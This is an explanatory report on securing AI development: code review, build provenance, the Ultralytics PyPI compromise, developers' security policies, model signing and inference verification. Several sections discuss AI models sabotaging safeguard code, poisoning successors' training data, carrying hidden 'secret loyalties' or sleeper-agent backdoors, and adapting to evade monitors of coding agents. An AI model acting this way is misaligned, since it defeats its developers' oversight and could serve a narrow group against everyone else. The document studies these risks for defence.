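Two-party review would have forced Tan to get every change past Collin, who had little time and had come to trust him. In February 2024, a small error in one of Tan's changes disabled a security feature. The repository lists Collin as the committer. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error, though Tan may have forged the entry. If the project had also granted review rights to one of Tan's apparent supporters, one attacker might have been able to act as both of the trusted people that Source L4 requires. Under SLSA,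 producers are meant to make sure that nobody controls two such accounts, but volunteers who know each other only by pseudonym have little way to check. An employer can do this much more easily because it knows who its staff are.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics makes a popular Python library for training and running image-recognition models. In December 2024, attackers published four harmful versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers download packages. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains how investigators traced these versions.

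Ultralytics had already adopted much of what this section describes. Its releases came from an automated workflow on GitHub. PyPI accepted them through Trusted Publishing, which gives a recognised workflow short-lived credentials so the project does not have to store a password-like token. Each release also had an attestation recorded in Sigstore's log.

According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first harmful version of Ultralytics appeared on the evening of 4 December and was available for about 12 hours. The attackers published another less than four hours after its removal, and that one was available for an hour. Both had valid attestations showing that they came from Ultralytics' real workflow, so a policy that checked only the repository and the build service would have accepted them.

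Investigators could still use the attestations to narrow their search. The attestations showed that nobody had uploaded the files with a stolen token, so the harmful code must have been in the repository or entered during the build. Investigators found that the attackers had targeted a cache of files that the workflow reused from one build to the next.

SLSA's Build L3 forbids this route by requiring that no build be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses. Ultralytics had accurate provenance for a build without that protection. A verifier therefore needs to know both which service ran the build and how well that service isolates its builds. SLSA has verifiers record the highest level at which they trust each builder. A policy requiring Build L3 could have rejected these releases if the verifier had judged the workflow correctly.

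Ultralytics' chief executive said that the attack appeared to have bypassed PyPI's provenance signing, according to Socket, a security company. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, the firm that helped build PyPI's attestations, disagreed, noting that the attestations were valid and blaming weaknesses in Ultralytics' workflow. Woodruff's account fits the evidence better, because the attestations correctly described where the files came from. Users could easily make the same mistake as the chief executive if they take a valid attestation to mean that a package is safe.

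On 7 December, the attackers published two more versions without using the workflow. They used an old PyPI token that Ultralytics had never revoked, possibly from before it adopted Trusted Publishing. These versions had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository. A rule that rejected any Ultralytics release without provenance would have blocked both, but installation tools did not yet apply such rules. The first of the two stayed available for about eight hours.

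PyPI lets projects keep tokens alongside Trusted Publishing because not every platform supports the newer method. After the attack, its staff proposed looking for tokens that stay unused while a project keeps publishing through its workflow, since the project probably no longer needs them and can revoke them.

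## How AI developers adopted review and signing rules, 2023–2026

In 2023, companies that train the largest AI models began to publish their own rules for protecting code and weights. That July, Anthropic called for two-party control over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It compared this with vaults that need two keys and with review rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. It argued that even young AI companies without large budgets could adopt two-party control.

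The rule Anthropic described mostly governs access. For the code itself, the company recommended SLSA and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a general set of practices for producing software safely. It argued that using both would let people trace a deployed model back to its developer. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether a second person reviewed the changes that went into the model.

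Anthropic also wanted the US government to require both standards from AI companies and cloud providers that sell to it. Executive Order 14028 had already put similar pressure on software suppliers after the SolarWinds attack. Anthropic asked NIST to extend its framework to cover model development.

### Guidance from NIST and RAND

In July 2024, NIST published a voluntary profile by Booth and colleagues that supplements its general framework. NIST published a draft update of that framework in December 2025.

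*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, focuses on preventing model theft. It defines five security levels, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest the most capable states. It advises developers to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce how many people can access them.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' published policies by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows that RAND's scale has influenced several companies. Google DeepMind's policy recommends a security level in line with RAND's for each dangerous capability. The company recommends level 2 for a model that gives significant help with biological or chemical weapons and level 3 for one that has substantially accelerated AI development. It recommends level 4 for a model that could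 fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt that level. Magic, a smaller developer, also based its planned measures on RAND's report.

Limiting access makes both theft and tampering harder. But RAND's levels measure protection against theft, so a company that uses them as its target could reach a high level while still letting an engineer change the training code alone.

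### What Anthropic put in place

In September 2023, Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable (Anthropic, 2023). In October 2024, the company added non-binding plans for the next tier of protection, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The plans included mandatory review of production code, security team review of infrastructure changes, and provenance for software packages.

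The company activated the tier in May 2025, when it launched its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls, including these changes to code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure:

- Some changes need additional reviews.
- Engineers must sign their commits cryptographically.
- Designated teams own the critical parts of the code.
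- Claude helps to review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

The build pipeline verifies signatures using the SLSA framework. Employees' devices run only approved software. Access to model weights requires two-party authorization, and the person requesting it must present a physical security key.

Assigning owners fits the evidence that human reviewers give more useful comments on code they know. The rest is harder to judge because the report doesn't specify which changes need additional reviews or how many reviewers they need. It also gives no SLSA level for the build pipeline, and the Ultralytics attack showed how important its security is.

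Anthropic uses Claude to help re-review minor updates to pull requests that colleagues have already approved. This is a sensible place to save effort, because a strict rule cancels the approval whenever the author edits the change, and reviewers must then reread nearly the same lines. But if Claude alone decides that an update is minor, the engineer merges something slightly different from what the second person approved. Anthropic describes Claude as augmenting its review, but does not say whether a person must also approve each update.

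Anthropic requires the companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, and its list for them includes multi-party code review and integrity verification.

The ASL-3 standard has a large exception for insiders. The standard covers only "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without any access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who has lasting access to those systems, or can request temporary access, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and is out of scope. Until that month, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's list of revisions.

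The exception covers exactly the people who can request access through the two-party access system. The system still restricts them, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections as a whole would stop them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that defending against such insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

According to the risk report, people review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases, which contain "some research code" and the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities and mismatches between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. Flagging these mismatches could help reviewers who rely too heavily on the author's description. Anthropic also runs automatic tests of security rules.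 For example, a test confirms that two machines can't exchange traffic if they should never be able to.

Together, Anthropic's statements cover less than its 2023 proposal, which applied to all systems involved in development. Much research code remains outside the shared codebases, so the automatic reviewer is mainly useful for infrastructure. This gap matters if unreviewed research code can easily affect a model that the company later releases.

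### What other developers have published

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists security practices that the company will require for models with "High" capability, its second-highest category of risk. All changes to systems, applications and infrastructure must be authorised, documented, tested and approved before deployment, and changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review". OpenAI also calls for records of changes and a way to reverse them. The list appears in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards, so it is less clear how firm the requirements are.

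OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company intends to comply with new laws. Its security section lists multi-party approval for access to weights but doesn't mention code review or signing, though the list is explicitly incomplete. OpenAI (2026) described its earlier framework as still the foundation of its approach. By August 2026, the company was rewriting that earlier framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

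The table compares these documents with Anthropic's and with the policies of four other developers as METR recorded them in December 2025. "Silent" means the security passages, or METR's quotations from them, do not mention the control. "Unclear" means METR's classification of a policy does not show whether it includes the control.

| Developer | Review of changes | Signing | Protection against unauthorised modification |
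|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Human review before code enters shared codebases | Signed commits; signature checks in the build pipeline | A stated goal since 2026 |
| OpenAI | Multi-person review for critical infrastructure | Silent | Authorisation for all modifications; integrity of critical assets is a stated aim |
| Google DeepMind | Silent | Silent | Silent; sets security levels in line with RAND's |
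| Meta | Silent | Silent | Limits access and guards against hacking and theft; silent on modification |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; commits to preventing unauthorised access to weights |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; commits to preventing unauthorised access to weights |

A safety policy's failure to mention a control is poor evidence that the company lacks it. Google, for example, relies on both code review and provenance for its ordinary software. Safety policies are meant to explain how a company will respond to dangerous capabilities, so a company may not think to list its ordinary engineering rules in them. But without a public statement, outsiders can't tell whether those rules also apply to training code and weights, or notice if the company relaxes them.

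Meta, as quoted by METR, promises to protect models in its most dangerous category against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". This wording leaves Meta to decide what cost is too high.

### From theft to tampering

Developers first wrote most of these policies because they feared that someone would steal a model and run it without safeguards. Even Anthropic's stricter code review was part of a standard for protecting weights from theft. Over the following year, developers paid more attention to the risk that people or AI systems might alter a model without stealing it.

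Some of the best defences against theft of model weights do not prevent tampering. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which works because the files are enormous. At 10 megabytes a second, copying two terabytes would take more than two days, during which someone might detect the transfer. A harmful edit to the reward code might be a few hundred bytes long, and it never has to leave the company's systems. Stealing the weights requires permission to read them, whereas tampering requires permission to change something that affects them, which far more employees may have. After such an edit, customers would receive the altered model through the normal release process, with a valid signature.

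AI systems gave developers another reason to worry about tampering. In 2025, OpenAI listed "undermining safeguards" among the capabilities that needed more research, giving the example of a model that embeds vulnerabilities in safeguard code. Anthropic's 2026 risk report has a chapter on sabotage by the company's own models, including planting hidden weaknesses in code and poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic uses Claude heavily for coding and data generation, which gives the model an insider's access to many projects at once. The company judged the overall risk "very low but not negligible", partly because it had found no sign that its models had dangerous goals.

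By 2026, the stated aim of security had also changed. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic defines the purpose of security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. The company wants to be sure that no insider, attacker or AI model has manipulated the training of its models.

### Secret loyalties and the people in charge

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described an extreme form of tampering in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A model with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its users and developer normally while working for one person or a small group. They argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials, a would-be ruler would need far fewer willing people. Armies and governments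 may buy their AI from a handful of companies, so a few people at one company could plant the loyalty before the customer receives the model. A disloyal model that helped build its successors might also pass the loyalty on to them.

The argument depends partly on whether anyone could create such a loyalty and keep it hidden during testing. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that they could. In *Sleeper Agents*, they trained models to behave badly under particular conditions and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. But a model that reacts to a simple trigger is much less sophisticated than one that pursues a person's interests over months in unfamiliar situations. The argument also requires governments to hand over a great deal of power to AI, which they could decline to do.

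Training a frontier model currently takes a large team, and several engineers might notice unexplained data or an odd change to the reward code. As AI systems take over more of that work, fewer people will see each change. Requiring a second person to review every change would preserve some of the protection a large team provides, because a conspirator would have to recruit or deceive somebody. Review would work much better for code than for training data, so a developer would also need to test finished models for hidden loyalties.

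A company's leaders are the people best placed to do this, so it matters whether a review rule binds them. Anthropic's wording suggests that it does. Its 2023 statement specified that "no person" should have lasting access to critical systems, and its 2025 report applies two-party authorization to "any employee" who needs access to weights. Neither statement mentions executives or explains who can change the rule. OpenAI requires multi-person approval for changes to critical infrastructure, also without mentioning executives. It states that the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes decisions about releasing models. An internal safety group advises but cannot block the decision, though the board can reverse it.

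Even if executives need a second approval, they may get it too easily. An engineer knows that refusing the chief executive's request could harm her career, and the chief executive may be able to replace her with someone more willing. The rule would constrain executives more if the approver for an executive's change worked outside that executive's chain of command, and if the board automatically received a record of every exception. Employees also need a safe way to report pressure. Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting violations of its safety policy in early 2026 and has a policy against retaliation, which should help if staff trust it.

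### Central records of development work

Review and access rules check one request at a time, so they can miss a pattern spread across many small changes. Anthropic's roadmap therefore includes a goal called "eyes on everything", under which the company would keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development and use AI systems to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders.

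The 2026 risk report gives some idea of the starting point by describing how Anthropic monitored Claude Code, the coding agent its staff use. For more than 90% of employees, another Claude model checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. This produced around 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filtered out common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a test, the checking model caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks. However, the attacks came from an older Claude model's simulated sessions, and a real insider could adapt to the monitor.

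Anthropic worries about sabotage, but it acknowledged that human approval, which monitoring is supposed to reinforce, was a weak check. Staff usually had to approve any agent command that was not on their list of permitted commands, though most let the agent change code without asking them. Almost none of the commands they reviewed were malicious, so they had become less cautious, and Anthropic thought that even simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant might succeed. The same kind of routine approval weakens human code review.

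As of 19 October 2026, the goal of central records was still open, with a target date of 1 January 2027. The roadmap's updates listed progress on several other goals, including a prototype for checking that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, but had no entry for this one. The public roadmap is redacted, so Anthropic may have done more than the roadmap shows. The timing matters because Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have most of its goals in place by then.

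According to the same update, Anthropic had been checking a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The checks found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught, and the company stopped running them routinely. A later check on another sample also found nothing. The existing reviews may be thorough, or the reviews and the sample checks may miss the same problems. The results would look the same in either case. Planting a few known faults in a sample that will never be used for training would help show which explanation is right.

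Central records also create a new target, because someone with access could edit them to hide a change or read them to learn a lot about how the company works. As one remedy, OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests logging AI agents' actions in a database that nobody can edit and having monitoring systems search it for evidence of harm.

### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not require two-person review, code signing or any other specific cybersecurity control.

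The clause about weights covers only "unauthorised" changes, so it doesn't apply if a company's rules let one executive alone approve a change to a model. It also doesn't expressly cover system prompts or monitoring rules. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised modification of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. Other kinds of incident, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape control, have their own definitions.

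Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter calls for developers of the most capable models to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by the models themselves. The measures include background checks for people who might gain access to unreleased weights, isolated environments for running models, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. Developers also have to review the software interfaces through which people and programs reach the weights, using a security team, automated checks or both.

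These interface reviews are the closest the Code comes to mandatory code review. They are meant to find vulnerabilities that could expose the weights, so they might not cover an engineer's change to the reward code. The legal framework that OpenAI published in 2026 closely follows the Code's categories, which may be why it mentions approval for access to weights but omits the broader rules on reviewing changes in the company's earlier framework.

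### The cost to research

Researchers reasonably object that these rules would slow their work. They often make a small edit, run an experiment, look at the result and edit again. Even if reviews were as quick as Google's, a researcher who had to wait three or four hours before every experiment might run two a day instead of ten. Most experiments fail and affect nobody, so much of that waiting would protect nothing. Delay also puts a company at a disadvantage against competitors that don't have the same rule, and it can slow safety research as much as any other kind.

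Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that security "can sometimes interfere with productivity" but thought that companies could limit the effect. Two years later, it reported that its new review rules had not significantly slowed engineering and credited Claude's help with routine changes, but it gave no measurements of either. The company had 5.2% of its employees in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had expected to need. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

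Anthropic has also looked into much stricter isolation. In May 2026, it doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and was running real workloads in them to find out how much they would reduce productivity. A published result would be very useful, since both sides of the argument currently rely on impressions.

Developers seem to answer the objection by exempting some research code from review, as Anthropic and Google do. In its November 2026 overview of its defences, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI assigns a different control to the research stage, which is to contain models in isolated environments.

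Exempting experiments is a fair compromise if the company enforces a boundary around them. Researchers could run unreviewed code on small models as often as they liked, but any model intended for release or internal use would have to come from a training run whose code had been reviewed. Provenance checks could enforce this automatically, just as a server rejects a program without the right attestations. Review would then delay only a few large training runs, which already take weeks, so a few more hours would hardly matter. Tampering with experiments would still be a risk, because it may lead the team to choose a worse training method and then implement it in reviewed code.

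### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read what these companies have promised and compare versions. Anthropic publishes its revisions, for example, so outsiders can see that it changed which insiders its commitments cover. They can also see that Anthropic and OpenAI hold security certifications such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, for which independent auditors examine a company's controls. These audits normally test a sample of cases against controls that the company itself has described. They can confirm that a review process exists and that staff generally follow it, but they were not designed to establish whether reviewers understand changes to a training run.

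Outsiders cannot see how often engineers bypass the rules. Anthropic's plans after the ASL-3 launch included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some existed, but the report includes no count of them. Customers also cannot inspect the repositories or rebuild a model from its source, as Debian users can with a package.

The law may discourage companies from being more specific. Under Senate Bill 53, a developer can face penalties for failing to follow its own published framework, so a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. Anthropic has also moved away from fixed lists of required controls, which it called "overly rigid". It is far easier to check whether engineers sign every commit than whether a company is "highly protected" against most attackers, although a fixed list can become outdated or force a company to keep a useless control.

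More detailed checks may become possible. Anthropic recently committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would have deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such access and protect the evaluators' independence. If the evaluators could see the repositories, they could count how many changes to training code a second person approved, how many used an exception, and how many of those exceptions were for executives. A company could publish these counts without helping attackers.

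## Signing model weights and checking which model is running, 2023–2026

Even if outside evaluators confirmed that two people had approved every change to a company's training code, they would still need to check that this code had produced the model customers use. Google (2023) proposed doing this with SLSA and Sigstore, which already exist for ordinary software, by treating a training run as a build and the training data as a dependency.

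The comparison with software works well for tracing where a model came from but poorly for review, because nobody can read the finished weights, which Google (2025) calls "uninspectable". Reviewers therefore have to examine the data, reward code and settings used in training, and then test the resulting model.

### Reviewing the inputs and testing the result

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's earlier safety goals, describes the company's attempts at both. Anthropic no longer routinely runs its sample checks of training data and rewards. Those checks looked for "egregious inconsistencies" with its constitution that Claude could detect, so they could easily miss a subtle fault or one that a compromised Claude ignored.

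After training, Anthropic tests the model's behaviour and uses interpretability methods to study what happens inside it. It has challenged its own conclusions using deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it intended. Under the archived goals, a company official could, and usually would, let staff use a new model internally before its assessment was complete, so the model might already be writing code for its successors during testing.

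Tests also reveal little about rare behaviour. If a model behaves well in 10,000 randomly chosen test conversations, its true failure rate could still be about 1 in 3,300, since a model with that rate would pass all 10,000 about 5% of the time. At a million conversations a day, it would fail about 300 times a day. Behaviour that depends on a secret trigger is even harder to find, because ordinary tests may never contain the trigger.

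### How model signing works

Test results are useful only if the organisation then runs the model it tested. In April 2025, Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, an AI security company, released a tool for signing models, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). They developed it through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. That June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out a standard format for the signatures. According to the tool's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), it works as follows:

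1. **Hash.** The tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. These include the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces (tokens) that the model processes. The tool can also divide large files and hash each piece.
2. **List.** It writes the name and hash of each file into a manifest.
3. **Sign.** It signs the manifest using a Sigstore identity, an ordinary key or certificate, or a key held in a hardware device. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files do not change.
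4. **Verify.** The recipient tells the tool which signer to expect. The tool checks the signature, hashes the recipient's files and compares the results with the manifest.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing one manifest for all of a model's files rather than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, someone could combine the weights of one version with the configuration of another, and every file would still pass the signature check. Hashing files in pieces also saves time because the pieces can be processed in parallel. At an assumed 2 gigabytes a second per process, hashing two terabytes of weights would take about 17 minutes with one process and about one minute with 16, if the disks could supply the data fast enough.

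CoSAI recommends that recipients verify a model as soon as they download it and again just before loading it into memory. The second check leaves less time for anyone to replace a file unnoticed.

### Who signs models, and what the signatures leave out

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs them just before publication. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model after training but before signing, and recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

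NVIDIA's software automatically checks the files it downloads for errors, but users have to check the signature themselves. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* instructs users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then run the verification tool. All three downloads come from NVIDIA's own services, so an intruder who controlled those services might be able to replace them together. A user who had saved an earlier copy of the certificate would notice that it had changed.

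NVIDIA's worked example uses Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not whether the copy matches what Meta released.

IBM also signs models in its Granite family, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. Kaggle, Google's platform for sharing models and data, has tested signing each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's account. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) argues that this would prevent someone from passing off a model as Meta's. It would not help if an attacker had taken over Meta's account.

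NVIDIA has extended the method to agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents, according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*. A person can read most of such a folder, so someone could properly review a skill before signing it.

Google argues that signing a model during training and verifying the signature at every later use would let users trust the model, provided that nobody had compromised the training infrastructure. That is a large assumption, because a signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before signing. CoSAI also states that signing does not by itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

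### What a full record would contain

A signed manifest identifies the finished model but doesn't describe how it was made. CoSAI wants producers to also sign claims about that process and about the model's properties, such as a test score. The table shows what a full provenance record might contain.

| Part of the record | Contents | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Hash of any earlier model that training built on | Whether the model descends from an untrusted one |
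| Data | Source and hash of every dataset version | Whether training used only approved data |
| Code | Exact source version, with its review record | Whether a second person approved it |
| Training configuration | Settings, random seeds, software versions and hardware | Whether anyone changed a setting |
| Checkpoints | Hash of each copy of the weights saved during training, with any restarts | Whether the run resumed from its own last checkpoint |
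| Later changes | The same details for each round of fine-tuning or compression | Whether the released model went through an undeclared step |
| Evaluations | Test versions, results and the hash of the model tested | Whether the results belong to this model |

The last row matters because developers often change a model after testing it. They may fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower task) or quantise it (store its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run). Either step produces a new file with a new hash. Just as a code approval should lapse when the author edits the change, test results should lapse when the weights change, unless the developer repeats the tests or can justify carrying the results over.

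If investigators found that someone had poisoned a dataset, they could also search the record for every model trained on it and every model that other teams had fine-tuned from those models.

In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues described details of training data, model version and hardware as future additions to model signing. The documentation for the signing tool's October 2025 release still described signed model descriptions as a plan, although a separate project generates SLSA provenance for models. Sigstore classed the tool as "alpha", an early stage of development.

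Even in a complete record, a producer could sign false claims. CoSAI accepts this and proposes that users decide which producers to trust and withdraw that trust if a claim proves false. Claims are more convincing if separate systems sign them, because a liar would then need to corrupt more than one system. For example, the training cluster could sign the settings and an independent tester could sign the results.

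### Why nobody can simply repeat the training

An independent rebuild of the software could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, but repeating a training run rarely produces the same weights, even without tampering.

One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues explain in *DiFR* (2025) that the order can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the machine is handling at once. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers.

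That experiment used a finished model. Training has the same rounding problem, and because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, small differences can accumulate. Long training runs may also stop and restart when machines fail. Special software can make a finished model's results identical on fixed hardware, according to Karvonen and colleagues, but real deployments often mix several kinds of chip.

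A mismatch between two training runs is not evidence of tampering. Repeating a whole run would also roughly double the cost of training, and few outsiders have the computing power to do so.

An auditor could use less compute by repeating only randomly chosen stretches between checkpoints and checking whether the results were close enough. If a run had 1,000 stretches, repeating 20 of them would take about 2% of the run's compute. The auditor would have about an 88% chance of repeating at least one altered stretch if an attacker had interfered with 100 of them, but only a 2% chance if the attacker had interfered with one. The auditor also has to allow for innocent differences, so a small enough alteration could go undetected. This method would not reveal data poisoned before training, because every repeated stretch would still match.

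### Checking which model produced an answer

Customers of most frontier models never receive the weights, so they have no files to verify. The developer can verify the files when it loads them, but an intruder could alter the weights in memory afterwards or divert some requests to another model.

In April 2026, Anthropic began work on "provable inference", an effort to sign a model's outputs in a way that ties them to a specific set of weights. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Anthropic was concerned that very sophisticated attackers might modify its models after training, to sabotage its work or make the models serve the attackers' goals.

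On 19 October 2026, Anthropic announced a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one fault that Anthropic called an "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". The company now calls the work "inference verification", because it thinks several methods could work and that "provable" suggests something narrower than necessary.

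Signing tokens can reveal that they changed on their way between machines, but it does not by itself show which weights produced them. If an intruder had altered the model, the system could sign that model's tokens too. Catching the glitch is a good sign that the signatures work in ordinary operation, but weak evidence that they would catch deliberate tampering. The announcement does not report how the check on weights works, how many outputs it covers, how often it raises false alarms, or whether it caught any models that Anthropic had altered as a test.

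### Replaying answers on a trusted copy

Karvonen and colleagues have published one method for such a check. One of them works at Anthropic, but the company has not said that its prototype uses this method.

When a model chooses its next token, it first gives every possible token a score. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier who has the same weights, the prompt and the seed that generated the noise can recalculate the totals. For each token in the answer, the verifier computes

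δ = (ℓ(v) + T·g(v)) − (ℓ(c) + T·g(c)).

Here c is the token the server sent, v is the token the verifier would have picked, ℓ is the model's score, g is the noise, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. δ is zero if the two tokens match, and otherwise measures how far the server's token fell short of the verifier's choice. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs normally produce. Replaying an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the verifier can process all its tokens at once.

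In tests on three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched when the server ran the model as claimed. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version quantised to 4 bits per weight. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model running on mixed hardware, the standard score missed a small change in temperature and a bug that affected 1% of tokens, though other ways of combining the scores worked better.

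Replay can also detect faults that leave the weights unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug that stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens, so Claude sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The bug went undetected for weeks, and checking the weights' hash would not have revealed it.

These experiments tested cheaper or misconfigured versions of a model, which differ from the original in nearly every answer. A saboteur might change only a few answers. If an attacker replaced 50 answers and the verifier replayed a random 1% of all traffic, the verifier would have about a 39% chance of replaying at least one of them. A model with a hidden trigger might also give almost the same answers as the original until someone used the trigger. Developers would therefore want to replay more of the traffic that matters most, such as code that a model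 writes for its own successors.

### Proofs for customers

Customers cannot reproduce a closed model's answers without its weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) and several other projects try to give customers evidence of which model is running without revealing the weights. In *IMMACULATE*, an auditor can check a sample of requests because a provider must cheat on a substantial share of them to save money.

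Cryptographic proofs can show that a provider carried out a computation correctly, but they require a lot of computation themselves. Song (2026), an independent researcher, reports in the preprint *FlashProve-Next* that one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). The default settings also tolerate errors in just under half of the computation, and the system is not designed to catch small alterations to an answer. These limits may be acceptable for detecting a provider who secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but a single altered answer could be enough for sabotage. *Sable* (2026) provides an exact proof, but in its current form it would reveal a closed model's weights.

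### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation relies on the chip instead of on replay or a mathematical proof. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key that is meant never to leave it. When a machine starts, it hashes the software it loads. The chip signs these hashes along with a random number that the verifier has just sent, which prevents anyone from reusing an old signature. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with the approved ones. To cover the model as well, the approved software must hash the weights and include the result in a signed statement.

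This adds little work to each answer, and a customer can check the statement without seeing the weights. But Song points out that customers must then trust the manufacturer's keys and built-in software, as well as the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from physical clues such as timing. The method also requires particular GPUs and does not work on some AI chips, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

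In February 2026, Anthropic's list of candidate security projects included a study of whether the company could use confidential computing throughout model development. Confidential computing protects data inside a chip while the chip processes it. That April, Anthropic chose two other projects from the list.

| Method | What it checks | What the verifier has to trust | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
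| Model signing | The files at loading | The signer and the signer's key | Changes before signing or after loading |
| Replay | A sample of answers | A reference copy of the model and its software | Rare changes that fall outside the sample |
| Cryptographic proof | The computation behind an answer | The mathematics and the published identity of the model | High cost; some systems tolerate small changes |
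| Hardware attestation | The software, and possibly the weights, that a machine loaded | The chip maker | Flaws in the chip or in the approved software |

A developer could combine these methods by signing the weights after training, using attestation to confirm that each server loaded them, and replaying a sample of answers on a reference copy to detect later changes. The reference copy would need the same signature check as the copies on the servers, and each extra copy of the weights would need protection from theft.

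### An approved model that behaves badly

Suppose an engineer means to halve a penalty in the scoring program but deletes it instead, and her colleague approves the mistake. A model trained with the approved code learns to give answers that the penalty would have discouraged. The company signs the weights, its servers load exactly those weights, and every replayed answer matches the original, so all the records are accurate even though the model behaves badly.

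These methods can establish who signed a model, whether it has changed since, and, with replay or attestation, whether the servers are running it, though only tests and experience can show how it behaves.

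## AI system changes that escaped or passed review, 2025–2026

Outsiders would struggle to notice a training mistake like the deleted penalty. Most of the faulty changes that became public in 2025 and early 2026 were simpler edits to a chatbot's instructions, a product's code or a running cloud service, and users saw the result. xAI, Amazon and OpenAI each had to explain such a change. Much of the evidence comes from these companies, which had reasons to downplay their mistakes.

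### Grok's instructions, February to July 2025

In February 2025, users found a new line in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The line told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee who thought the line would help had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

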